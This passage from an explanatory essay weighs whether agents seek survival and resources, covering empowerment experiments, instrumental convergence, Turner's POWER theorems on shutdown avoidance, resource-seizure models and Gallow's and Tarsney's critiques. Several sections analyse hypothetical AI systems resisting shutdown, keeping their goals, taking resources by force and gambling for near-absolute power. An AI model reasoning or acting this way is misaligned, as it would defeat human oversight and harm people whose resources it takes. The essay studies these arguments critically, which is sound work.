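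The empowered agents also stayed alive, but their behaviour was monotonous. In the four rooms, they alternated "ad nauseam" between the middle of a room, where they could reach the most cells, and the food, where they went when their energy ran low. With the cart, they held the pole near upright because small pushes there lead to many different outcomes.

Part of this difference comes from the horizon. The empowered agents in the four rooms looked five steps ahead, while the occupancy agents counted the whole discounted future. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, encountered the same limit on a 25-cell grid with food sources in opposite corners, eight steps apart. Their empowered agent also looked five steps ahead and stayed near one source. Looking ten steps ahead would have required too much computation, since five possible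 actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote mainly wanted to test the occupancy principle where an agent cannot see everything. Food came and went at random, and the agent had to visit a source to find out whether it was full. They compared it with an agent based on *active inference*, a theory in which agents seek preferred observations and try to reduce their uncertainty. This second agent explicitly preferred not to run out of energy and had no preference among other states. When the two lived for similar lengths of time, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. The occupancy agent again varied its actions when well fed and headed for food when its energy fell to about half the maximum. The grid was tiny, but the result shows that the behaviour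 does not require perfect information.

### Control, use and chance

An agent that always walks up has the same one-step empowerment as one that tries every direction, because both *could* reach five cells. But the agent that always walks up has zero action entropy, because its action never varies. Empowerment therefore rewards having options, while occupancy also rewards using them. This difference affects whether an agent hoards money or spends it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent seeking empowerment could stay in a small area from which it can reach many states.

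The measures also treat chance differently. The table gives the score in bits for a single step by an agent that is equally likely to press each of its buttons.

| Situation | Empowerment | Occupancy, actions only | Occupancy, actions and states | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five buttons, each leading to its own cell | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Five buttons, each leading to one of five cells at random | 0 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
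| One button, leading to one of five cells at random | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buttons that make no difference add to occupancy but not to empowerment, because occupancy includes the variety of button presses and, if β is above zero, the variety of random results.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that agents there jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever action they chose. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that room, while agents that looked further ahead spent less, because they could not reliably get food from there. In a smaller test, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an agent one choice between an action that reveals an unknown fact about its world and an action with a random result. If both weights are 1 and nothing can vary afterwards, the best policy takes the random action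 two times out of three. An agent that seeks variety may therefore learn less than a curious one.

Chance also explains the result of an experiment that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent shared an arena with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined it. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0 and almost all the time with β at 1, because a pet with more room makes the next state less predictable. This is one way of counting another creature's futures, which the example of the man who gives his savings to his daughter seemed to require. But the agent would do the same for a swarm of wasps, because the formula does not distinguish helping the pet from simply making the next state less predictable.

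### Choosing which options count

Computing empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by having a program learn a set of skills. If the program can identify the skill it used from the results, those skills give it control over what happens, so a state that allows many distinguishable skills has high empowerment. A second part of the program then learns to reach such states.

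They tried this in Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Without rewards from the game, the agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it built a shelter out of plants and tables. It also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. It reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in a typical run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without outside rewards. The empowered agent was doing more than avoiding death, since an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

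The agent seems to seek both survival and wealth because they keep its options open, but the evidence about wealth is weak. Ji and colleagues counted only changes to the agent's inventory towards empowerment. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could gain control over these by learning ways to harm itself. An agent that scores points for controlling its inventory has an obvious reason to collect things, so the gathering doesn't show much about whether empowerment alone leads to wealth. The fighting is more interesting, since the agent protected itself even though health did not count. Presumably it did so because it could do nothing with its inventory once it was dead.

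Another of their tests shows how much this choice can matter. A simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When all 42 measurements of the robot and ball counted, the robot went to the middle of the arena. When only the ball's position counted, the robot went to the ball, and its skills consisted of kicking it in different directions, even though nobody had set kicking as a goal.

### Whether avoiding death is built in

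Kiefer makes a similar objection to the survival results. He argues that occupancy agents avoid death because their designers model it as a state in which nothing ever changes again. In a more realistic model, dying would break down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and its parts would scatter into a much greater variety of arrangements. An agent that seeks variety should then find death attractive.

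Suppose a living agent has four actions with predictable results, while a dead one moves at random among 16 equally likely states at every step. If action entropy and state entropy count equally and the discount factor is 0.9, living forever is worth 13.9 and being dead is worth 27.7, so the agent should die as soon as possible.

The best reply is to count only the agent's own actions, as most of the experiments did. A corpse then scores zero however widely its atoms scatter, because it does not choose where they go, and its empowerment is zero for the same reason. Kiefer points out that this requires a model in which the agent and its actions are separated from the rest of the world in advance, which he regards as a hidden constraint in favour of staying alive. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that survival enters their theory through how it treats terminal states, but they see this as different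 from giving the agent a preference for living.

They are right that it is different, because any account of an agent's options has to say what counts as an action, and doing so does not by itself make the agent avoid death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues showed this with an agent that scored points for choosing evenly among its available actions, with no credit for having more of them. Its score was the entropy of its choices minus the logarithm of the number of actions available. The best possible score with four actions is ln 4 − ln 4, and a dead agent's score is ln 1 − ln 1, so both are zero. This agent lived in the same rooms with the same rules about death, but it had no incentive to avoid dying and soon starved. Modelling death as the loss of all choice therefore produces self-preservation only if the agent also gains something from having more choices.

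Kiefer's objection still applies when the designers decide what counts as death. A pole tilted at 40 degrees can move in many ways, and it ends the agent's life only because the researchers set the limit at 36. We learn little about why living things try to survive from an agent that avoids that angle. Starvation is a better example because an animal that runs out of energy stops acting.

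## The claim that goals come first and options are means

A more familiar explanation of why agents stay alive and gather resources is that they already want something and are more likely to get it if they are alive and well supplied. Keeping options open is then only a means to what they want, and an agent that wanted nothing would have no reason to do it. On this view, a trader buys low and sells high because she wants the money for something.

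### A chess robot that protects itself

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If the robot chooses its actions by how much chess they lead to, it will try to stop people from switching it off, even without a fear of death, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these.

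In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that some things, such as survival, would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad disputes this step from the value claim to the behaviour claim.

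Bostrom's argument for survival applies only if an agent's goal extends into the future and the agent can help achieve it by being there. Someone who wants only to finish a crossword this evening has no reason of this kind to be alive next week. A program that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular copy, since another could pursue the same goal. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping one's goals unchanged is in a sense a more fundamental means than staying alive. Survival may seem more fundamental to people because they usually also want to live for its own sake.

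Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but nobody has a drive to do it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with plane tickets. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but we don't need to suppose that they enjoy buying tickets, because they bought them to get somewhere.

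An agent that treats options as means will also give them up when its goal requires it. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but as Arbital notes, it will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely. This view easily explains why the man gives his savings to his daughter, which was a difficult case for the theory that people seek open futures. He wants her to be well off, and the money is useful for that.

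Alexander Turner, a computer scientist who has studied power-seeking mathematically, thinks the entropic account has the order backwards. In his view, intelligent behaviour often leads an agent to keep its options open, but doing so does not necessarily make the agent behave intelligently. He does find it plausible that people have built-in habits that push them to maintain or increase their power. Arbital similarly treats human curiosity as a separate drive that natural selection produced, whereas a purely calculating agent would value information only for its uses. People may therefore want money partly for its own sake, even if that desire arose because money is useful.

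The weakness of this view is that it doesn't explain where final goals come from. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If so, making an agent more intelligent would not by itself give it one goal rather than another. Its goals would have to come from a designer, a human template or some other source. Wissner-Gross was trying to explain where goals come from, while Omohundro and Bostrom take them as given.

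### Keeping options for wants you can't predict

An agent that already knows what it wants may still have a reason to keep more than one option, because its wants may change. The economist David Kreps made this idea precise in 1979 in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*.

Suppose a man is booking a table for next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both at the same prices. If he knew he would want fish, the third would be no better for him than the first. But suppose he is equally likely to want either dish, and that getting the one he wants is worth 1 and getting the other 0. Each of the first two restaurants is then worth 0.5 to him on average, and the third is worth 1. He prefers the longer menu even though he will eat only one dish and doesn't value having a choice for its own sake.

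Kreps proved that a much wider class of preferences can be explained this way. The person must be able to rank all the possible menus consistently and must never rank a menu below a shorter one that it contains. Also, if adding a dish to some menu makes no difference to him, adding it to a longer version of that menu must make no difference either. It is then always possible to write down a list of later moods, and a worth for each dish in each mood, so that the person ranks menus by

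V(menu) = Σ (worth of the best dish on the menu in mood s)

where Σ adds up the results for all the moods s. Someone who meets these conditions chooses *as if* he wanted options in order to satisfy wants that he can't yet predict.

This strongly supports the view that options are means, because it explains almost any orderly taste for flexibility in terms of goals. However, the words "as if" make the theorem hard to use against the opposite view. Suppose a woman likes having more dishes to choose from and ranks menus by the number of dishes on them. She meets all of Kreps's conditions. His formula fits her if it has one mood for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 and everything else 0, since the sum over moods is then the number of dishes on the menu. An observer who saw only her choices of menu could not tell whether she was unsure what she would want or just liked long menus.

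The conditions also don't hold for everyone. A man trying to give up smoking may prefer a shop that doesn't sell cigarettes to one that sells the same goods plus cigarettes.

### The arithmetic of random goals

An observer who doesn't know what somebody else wants can use similar reasoning. Suppose each option's worth to a stranger is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and that the stranger will take the best option available. The chance that all of k options are worth less than some number x is xᵏ. It follows that the best of them is worth k/(k + 1) on average. For the shop with three goods, this gives:

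| Coins in hand | Bundles within reach | Average worth of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.89 |

Here, more money always helps on average if it adds bundles, but by less and less. The first three coins add 0.25, and the last five add only about 0.06.

The averages don't show that many customers gain nothing from the extra coins. Each of the eight bundles is equally likely to be a customer's favourite, and she can buy three of them with ten coins but not with five. The extra coins therefore help three customers in eight and make no difference to the other five.

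Treating the bundles as independent probably also exaggerates the gain. Someone who likes the 2-coin good will tend to like most bundles that contain it, and the more alike the bundles are in worth, the less she gains by having more of them. If they were all worth the same to her, having eight would be no better than having one. The number of options also wouldn't matter to someone who picked a bundle at random, since she would always get 0.50 on average.

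### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) extended this reasoning to agents that act over many steps. An accompanying blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, compares an AI that wants paperclips with one that wants blue pixels on a webcam and one that wants people to look happy. These goals have almost nothing in common, but all three would give the AI a reason to resist shutdown and acquire computing resources.

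Turner and colleagues used a standard model called a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. A goal is a *reward function*, R, which gives the agent a number of points for each step it spends in a state. As in the occupancy experiments, a discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later points count for less. The *optimal value* of a state s, written V*(s), is the most an agent with that goal could expect to collect from there onwards. They define the POWER of a state as

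POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E takes the average over many possible goals. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as the agent looks further ahead.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall, where it must then choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. The reward for each state, including being off, is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The reward for being off measures how good things are by the robot's own goal while it is off. Shutdown leads to only one future, so its POWER is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can pick the better of two futures, so the hall's POWER is 2/3.

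The robot's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. It turns right if (1 − γ) times the hall's reward, plus γ times the better room's reward, is more than the reward for being off. This happens for a fraction 1/2 + γ/6 of all goals.

| Discount γ | Share of goals for which the robot stays on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 58 percent |
| 0.9 | 65 percent |
| Close to 1 | 67 percent |

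If the robot cares only about the next step, the rooms don't affect its choice, and it is as likely to shut down as to stay on. With eight rooms instead of two, a very far-sighted robot stays on for about 89 percent of goals.

### The theorem on avoiding shutdown

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose the robot is very far-sighted and gets 3 points a step for being off, 2 for being in one room and 1 for being in the other. With these rewards, it shuts down. But the three rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and the robot shuts down in the two that give 3 points to being off and stays on in the other four.

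Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. They compared two sets of long-run outcomes an agent could end up in. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set may share states with the agent's remaining long-run possibilities. If both conditions hold, at least as many ways of shuffling any goal's rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

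An absorbing state, such as shutdown or death, offers only one long-run outcome. Far-sighted agents tend to avoid it if they could instead stay alive and settle permanently in either of two other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost may be about to catch the player on the left, while thousands of long-run outcomes are open on the right. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy is not to go left, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's scoring.

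This supports the value claim about survival well, but it is weaker evidence about what real agents will do, because nobody chooses a goal by shuffling rewards. An engineer who builds a machine to switch itself off when the job is done has deliberately chosen one of the minority of goals that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice. Their results also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do.

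The state with more POWER isn't always the best one to go to. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is best for two thirds of random goals. Travellers who each want to reach one of three cities could face a similar choice between an airport that serves all three and a nearby bus station that serves only two but is quicker. The airport keeps more options open, but the bus is better for two travellers in three.

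POWER can also overstate what an agent is able to do. Someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win if they don't know what it is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, based on the best plan the agent knows of rather than the best that exists. In their example, an agent could reach five final states, two of which require finding one exact action among an astronomical number. Before it knows anything about its world, it acts at random and has a POWER of 1/2. Learning alone raises this to 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it finds all five.

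"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" favours POWER over empowerment partly because empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of horizon. In some worlds, a state's empowerment keeps rising and falling as the horizon grows one step at a time. The usual form of empowerment also depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose one traveller can choose Monday's city and Tuesday's city separately, while another's choice on Monday also determines her city on Tuesday. If both can reach the same cities on each day, they have equal empowerment at every horizon, but the first is more likely to get what she wants on both days.

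### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

The theorem on shutdown doesn't directly cover wealth. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already built a model centered on resources.

The model's universe consists of separate regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Having more resources in a region can make more actions available there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's goal assigns a value to the final state of each region, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total value. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same value to it.

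Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent will take resources from a region to which it is indifferent. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that may need some resources to carry out, but loses none of them and produces new ones. A *free lunch* needs no resources to start. They prove that if a cheap lunch is available and the agent's best plan leaves the necessary resources unused, at least one equally good plan exploits the region. If the new resources would also let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without them, *every* best plan exploits the region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

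One example is a universe made of bits, each of which starts as 0 or 1. An agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region containing 0, 0, 0 and is indifferent to one containing 1, 1, 1. Without touching the second region, it can burn one of its own 0s and use the energy to flip another, leaving it with one 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region instead, it can flip all three of its own to 1. Even if it valued 1s in the second region a tenth as much as its own, it would still burn them, because that gives it a total value of 3 rather than 1.3.

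Similarly, a trader may not care about the company whose shares she buys, but if she can buy them cheaply and sell them for more, she ends up with money for things she does care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "cheap lunch" as a plan that recovers the resources it uses, just as solar panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to build them. Their formal definition is stricter, because no step of the plan may use anything up. A trade that ties up her cash for a month, or might lose it, fits the solar-panel comparison better than the formal definition.

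Benson-Tilsen and Soares were mainly concerned with very powerful AI systems. They argue that such a system would trade with people only while trading brought in more than taking resources by force. That conclusion depends on how easy it is to take resources in their model, where resources are never a burden and other agents appear only as part of how a region responds to an action. The model can represent death only crudely, as a rule that after certain events none of the agent's actions have any effect. It gives a clear reason to gather resources when they are easy to get and useful, but does not show how often that is the case.

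### What a larger set of lotteries implies

Tarsney seeks a more general result. He assumes only that the agent assigns a worth, or *utility*, to each final outcome and picks the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In his sense, an agent has more power when its plans give it a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to choose from.

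He then considers an agent with a randomly generated goal. The goal can come from any distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a goal any more or less likely, no range of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes. The independent draws that gave k/(k + 1) are one special case.

He compares sets of lotteries in four ways. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

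| How the larger set compares with the smaller | What an agent with a random goal chooses |
|---|---|
| Contains it (*inclusion*) | The larger, more often than not |
| Extends beyond it in every direction (*interiority*) | The larger, with probability 1 |
| Contains a copy of it with the outcomes relabelled | The larger, at least as often as the smaller |
| Extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | The larger, more often than not |

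A survivor's options include a dead agent's if the survivor could get the same lottery by doing nothing. In that case, no goal makes death the better choice, and some make it worse. Other goals leave the agent indifferent, so it doesn't always choose the larger set of options. In the shop example, if tastes are random and independent, three customers in eight strictly prefer having ten coins to having five. If the rest choose either amount with equal probability, about 69 percent of all customers choose ten.

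Interiority has a stronger effect than inclusion. Suppose that a woman with little money can set the probability of each of three outcomes anywhere between 30 and 40 percent, as long as they add up to 100. With more money, she can set each between 20 and 50 percent. Before, the best she could do was to give her favourite outcome 40 percent and the others 30 percent each. Now she can give her favourite 50 percent and her least favourite 20. Unless she is indifferent between the outcomes, this is an improvement however she ranks them, and she should be willing to accept some small risk or sacrifice to get the money. Under inclusion alone, she might accept such a risk or sacrifice for some goals, but not for every goal.

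Tarsney thinks that survival, too, usually enlarges the set in every direction. The exception is when the lottery that would follow the agent's death lies exactly on the edge of the set available to a survivor. This may be common, because if an outcome requires the agent to be alive, death reduces its probability to zero, and no survivor can make it lower. For example, someone whose only goal is never to set foot in Glasgow will achieve it if she dies, but she can also achieve it while alive and penniless, so neither a longer life nor more money would improve her chances.

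Information fits into the same scheme, because an agent can always ignore free information and do what it would have done anyway, so learning never removes a lottery from the set. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

Tarsney anticipates the objection that such results are trivial, and quotes J. Dmitri Gallow's complaint in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. He replies that elementary results can still be informative, partly because they show when an agent will take risks to gain power. This seems right, but the assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Once we grant that money lets an agent shift the odds in every direction, we need little further argument to show that money is useful.

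### Why no ranking of power covers every choice

Most real choices involve trade-offs, so one option's set of lotteries rarely contains the other's. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling their outcomes. Suppose a student can become a lawyer or a doctor. These careers lead to different outcomes, so neither set contains the other. But if medicine's outcomes included a counterpart for every possibility in law, plus others, an observer who didn't know what the student wanted might expect her to choose medicine.

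Even this can fail. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent that goes up gets outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that goes down can choose between two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of A and B, and the other gives A only 1/6 and B 2/3. Going down therefore offers a mirror image of the upper lottery and an extra one. But an agent will go up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it is useful only to agents that would go down anyway.

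Tarsney then proves that no other measure can fix this. There is no ranking of *all* possible situations that random agents tend to follow in every case. To see why, suppose a diplomat will be posted to one of three cities. She can veto one city, which leaves the other two equally likely, or campaign for one, which raises its chance to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

| What the diplomat wants | Chance of a good posting if she vetoes | If she campaigns |
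|---|---|---|
| Two cities are good and one is bad | 1 | 4/5 |
| One city is good and two are bad | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A person who is easy to please needs the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one who is hard to please needs the power to promote the best. Someone who doesn't know which she is can't say whether the veto or the campaign gives her more useful power, even if all three cities are interchangeable.

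This limits what we can predict from the view that goals come first when we don't know the goals. We still have reason to expect a trader to prefer more money to less when nothing else differs, but we can't predict whether she will prefer a safe investment that rules out ruin or a risky one that might make her rich.

### Prediction near absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The diplomat would then pick her favourite city, and it wouldn't matter whether she was easy or hard to please. No other position could be better for her, whatever she wanted. Real agents are very unlikely to have such power. But small changes in an agent's set of lotteries make only small differences to its prospects, so near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

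How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and a bid for absolute power would bring the worst outcome with probability p and the best outcome otherwise. If its present prospects are worth 0.3, the gamble is worthwhile whenever p is below 70 percent. If they are worth 0.95, p has to be below 5 percent. Tarsney therefore expects most goals to make it worthwhile for an agent to seek near-absolute power when it has a good chance of getting it, unless the agent is already doing very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice.

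An agent might also refuse a larger set of options because it objects to seeking power at all. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have arbitrarily strong aversions to power, no goal is certain to make them choose the larger set. But he thinks that an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose more power more often than not. This argument is much weaker when we know something about the agent's upbringing or design.

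A person can have absolute power over an outcome without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each go along with any other topping someone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of getting her way only if nobody else can stop her. In a world with many such people, even the most powerful can't get close to absolute power. Tarsney thinks we might then learn little from the usefulness of power about what an agent with unknown goals will do.

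## The objection that useful things are not always pursued

A billion dollars would help most people do more of what they want, yet very few people try to become billionaires. Gallow says he doesn't expect to try, because the money would be worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

Suppose a man's life is worth 60 to him now and would be worth 100 if he were a billionaire. Trying to become one would lose him 5 in evenings and weekends, whether or not he succeeded. If his chance of success is 1 percent, he gains 0.4 on average from trying, which is less than the 5 he loses, so he should not try. Trying is worthwhile only if his chance is above 12.5 percent. The value claim is true of this man, since the money would be useful to him, but the behaviour claim is false.

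Gallow thinks people miss this gap partly because of how they talk about incentives. When someone says that an intelligent machine will be "incentivised" to get resources, they may mean that resources would be useful to it, or that going after them would be its best choice. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal only means making it more likely, buying a lottery ticket promotes becoming a billionaire, though that is rarely a good reason to buy one.

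Some people have replied to Gallow that getting resources would cost a superintelligent machine very little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about the machine's desires. This answer is incomplete because it leaves out ability. The man's 12.5 percent threshold depends on what he wants, but a much more able man with the same desires would have a better chance of success and so might have good reason to try.

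### When extra options are a burden

Options can also have drawbacks once an agent has them. The usual argument against this, explained in Pomona College's philosophy course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that nobody has to take an extra option, so someone who doesn't want it is no worse off and someone who does is better off. Gerald Dworkin rejected this argument in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). Other notes from the same course point out that standard microeconomics is committed to the view he rejected. Kreps's theorem also assumes it.

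The simplest drawback of having more options is the effort of choosing. If the value of each dish to a diner is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of nine dishes is worth 0.90 on average and the best of fifty is worth 0.98. But if the effort of reading about each dish subtracts 0.01, she ends up with 0.81 from the nine-dish menu and 0.48 from the fifty-dish menu, slightly less than the 0.49 she would get from a menu with one dish.

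An economist could reply that she should read nine dishes and ignore the other forty-one. That works for menus, so Dworkin needs cases where people can't ignore the new option. One of his cases is prenatal testing. Once parents can find out whether a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome, and can legally end the pregnancy, having a child with that condition becomes much more a matter of choice. Parents who would have preferred not to face the decision can't avoid it by declining the test, because declining is now also a choice, and other people may hold them responsible for it.

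Other people's reactions can also make an option dangerous. Robbers have more reason to threaten a shop assistant who can open the safe than one who can't. Gallow mentions a milder version of this problem, in which having more options than one's neighbours causes resentment and spoils friendships.

Dworkin used a similar point against Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would want the most extensive liberty that everyone could share. According to the Pomona College notes, Dworkin objected that they couldn't know this, since most people want less liberty than that. They want limits on drug use and pollution, for example.

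None of this makes poverty or death attractive. *Do we have too much choice* lists Dworkin among the theorists who seem to assume that more choice matters only up to about the level that well-off people in rich countries already have. If they are right, the value claim may fail for somebody who already has three million coins, though it still holds for somebody with three.

### Desires drawn at random

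Gallow then looks for a version of the behaviour claim that might hold for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly assigns each complete way the world could turn out a number that measures how well it would satisfy her. All the numbers have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and each is independent of the others. Gallow then describes a decision and asks which act would have the highest expected utility for Sia.

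Some desires give an agent no reason to gather resources. If she only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building better technology first would just delay the milk. But the behaviour claim is about what agents will *usually* do, so a few exceptions don't refute it.

Gallow's first main result is that in a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favour either. For every set of desires that favours the first act, there is an equally likely set that favours the second, in which whatever was above average is now equally far below it, and vice versa. This holds even if one act keeps Sia alive and the other kills her, provided that she has no decisions to make afterwards.

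With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others. Gallow shows this by also assuming that the random numbers all follow the same bell curve. Suppose one act has a certain result, while each of two others could lead to any of four results with equal probability. The value of an uncertain act is the average of four random numbers, and it is usually middling because good and bad results tend to cancel out. The certain act is more often very good or very bad. It comes out best about 40 percent of the time, and each of the others about 30 percent. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

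This bias towards leaving less to chance doesn't obviously favour survival or wealth. Gallow notes that Sia can't easily predict what she will do after making herself more intelligent, and that if she is very disruptive, staying alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Similarly, a trader who keeps her cash in a drawer leaves less to chance than one who buys shares.

When Sia has only a few acts to choose from, none of them is very unlikely. A given act has an even chance of being better than any one alternative, and if it is better than one, it is more likely to be better than the others. The probability that Sia chooses a particular act out of n is therefore at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. If one of three acts is to shut herself down for good, she will choose it at least a quarter of the time. This result requires that Sia can care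 about how an outcome comes about, not only about the outcome itself. Otherwise, in some decisions a gamble could never be her single best choice, because she could always bring about her favourite outcome directly.

### Why more choices need not mean more safety

The results change when Sia has further choices to make later. In a five-day version of one of Gallow's examples, she can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's, until the fifth day, when she must take the prize. She has five possible plans, and four of them begin with waiting. Suppose she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, which philosophers call *resolute* choice. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she has an 80 percent chance of waiting on the first day.

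A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later, rather than assuming that she will stick to a plan, and chooses her first step accordingly. She compares the first prize with the best of the other four, so she too waits unless the first is her favourite. Gallow concludes that both kinds of agent are biased towards choices that allow more choices later, though he sees no reason to expect the bias to be equally strong in both.

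The same reasoning biases Sia towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and could change her desires today so that she would certainly choose the first. Two of the three possible outcomes require her to keep her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue.

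Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disagree with Bostrom, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that drops a goal isn't thereby failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems right about the moment after the change, but Sia decides beforehand, when her old desires still give her a reason to care which prize she will get. Her bias towards keeping her desires is also not a bias towards staying alive. A reader of Gallow's draft suggested that it was, and Gallow replied that an agent that dies neither keeps its desires nor changes them.

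A preference for having more choices later looks much more like a preference for survival and money, but Gallow denies that it is one. His main example is Russian roulette. Sia can end the game and stay alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most three rounds.

| Plan | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
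| Take the safe option at once | 100 percent |
| Play once, then stop | 83 percent |
| Play twice, then stop | 69 percent |
| Play all three rounds | 58 percent |

Three of the four plans begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia is resolute and equally likely to favour any of the plans, she plays at least one round 75 percent of the time, and her overall chance of dying is about 22 percent. Her bias against leaving things to chance would make her a little more likely to choose the safe plan than any of the others, but Gallow still expects her to play. Playing makes further choices possible without guaranteeing them, and her bias towards choices requires only that they be possible. A sophisticated Sia is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but Gallow thinks she also leans towards playing.

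The example shows that seeking later choices differs from seeking survival, but it doesn't show that the two often conflict. In this game, the only way to get more choices is to risk death, and the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. In life, staying safe usually leaves more choices. If the safe option led to a town with ten things to do, counting choices in the same way would favour safety. Gallow accepts that the result depends on the decision Sia faces, and he knows of no natural way to say how likely she is to face one decision or another. His argument therefore can't establish whether agents with random desires would protect themselves most of the time.

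Gallow gives even less detail about resources. Money often brings further choices, but he points out that other people do too, because they keep forcing decisions on us. An agent that got rid of everyone else and took their property might have fewer decisions left to make. He also warns that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

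### The reply that the models leave resources out

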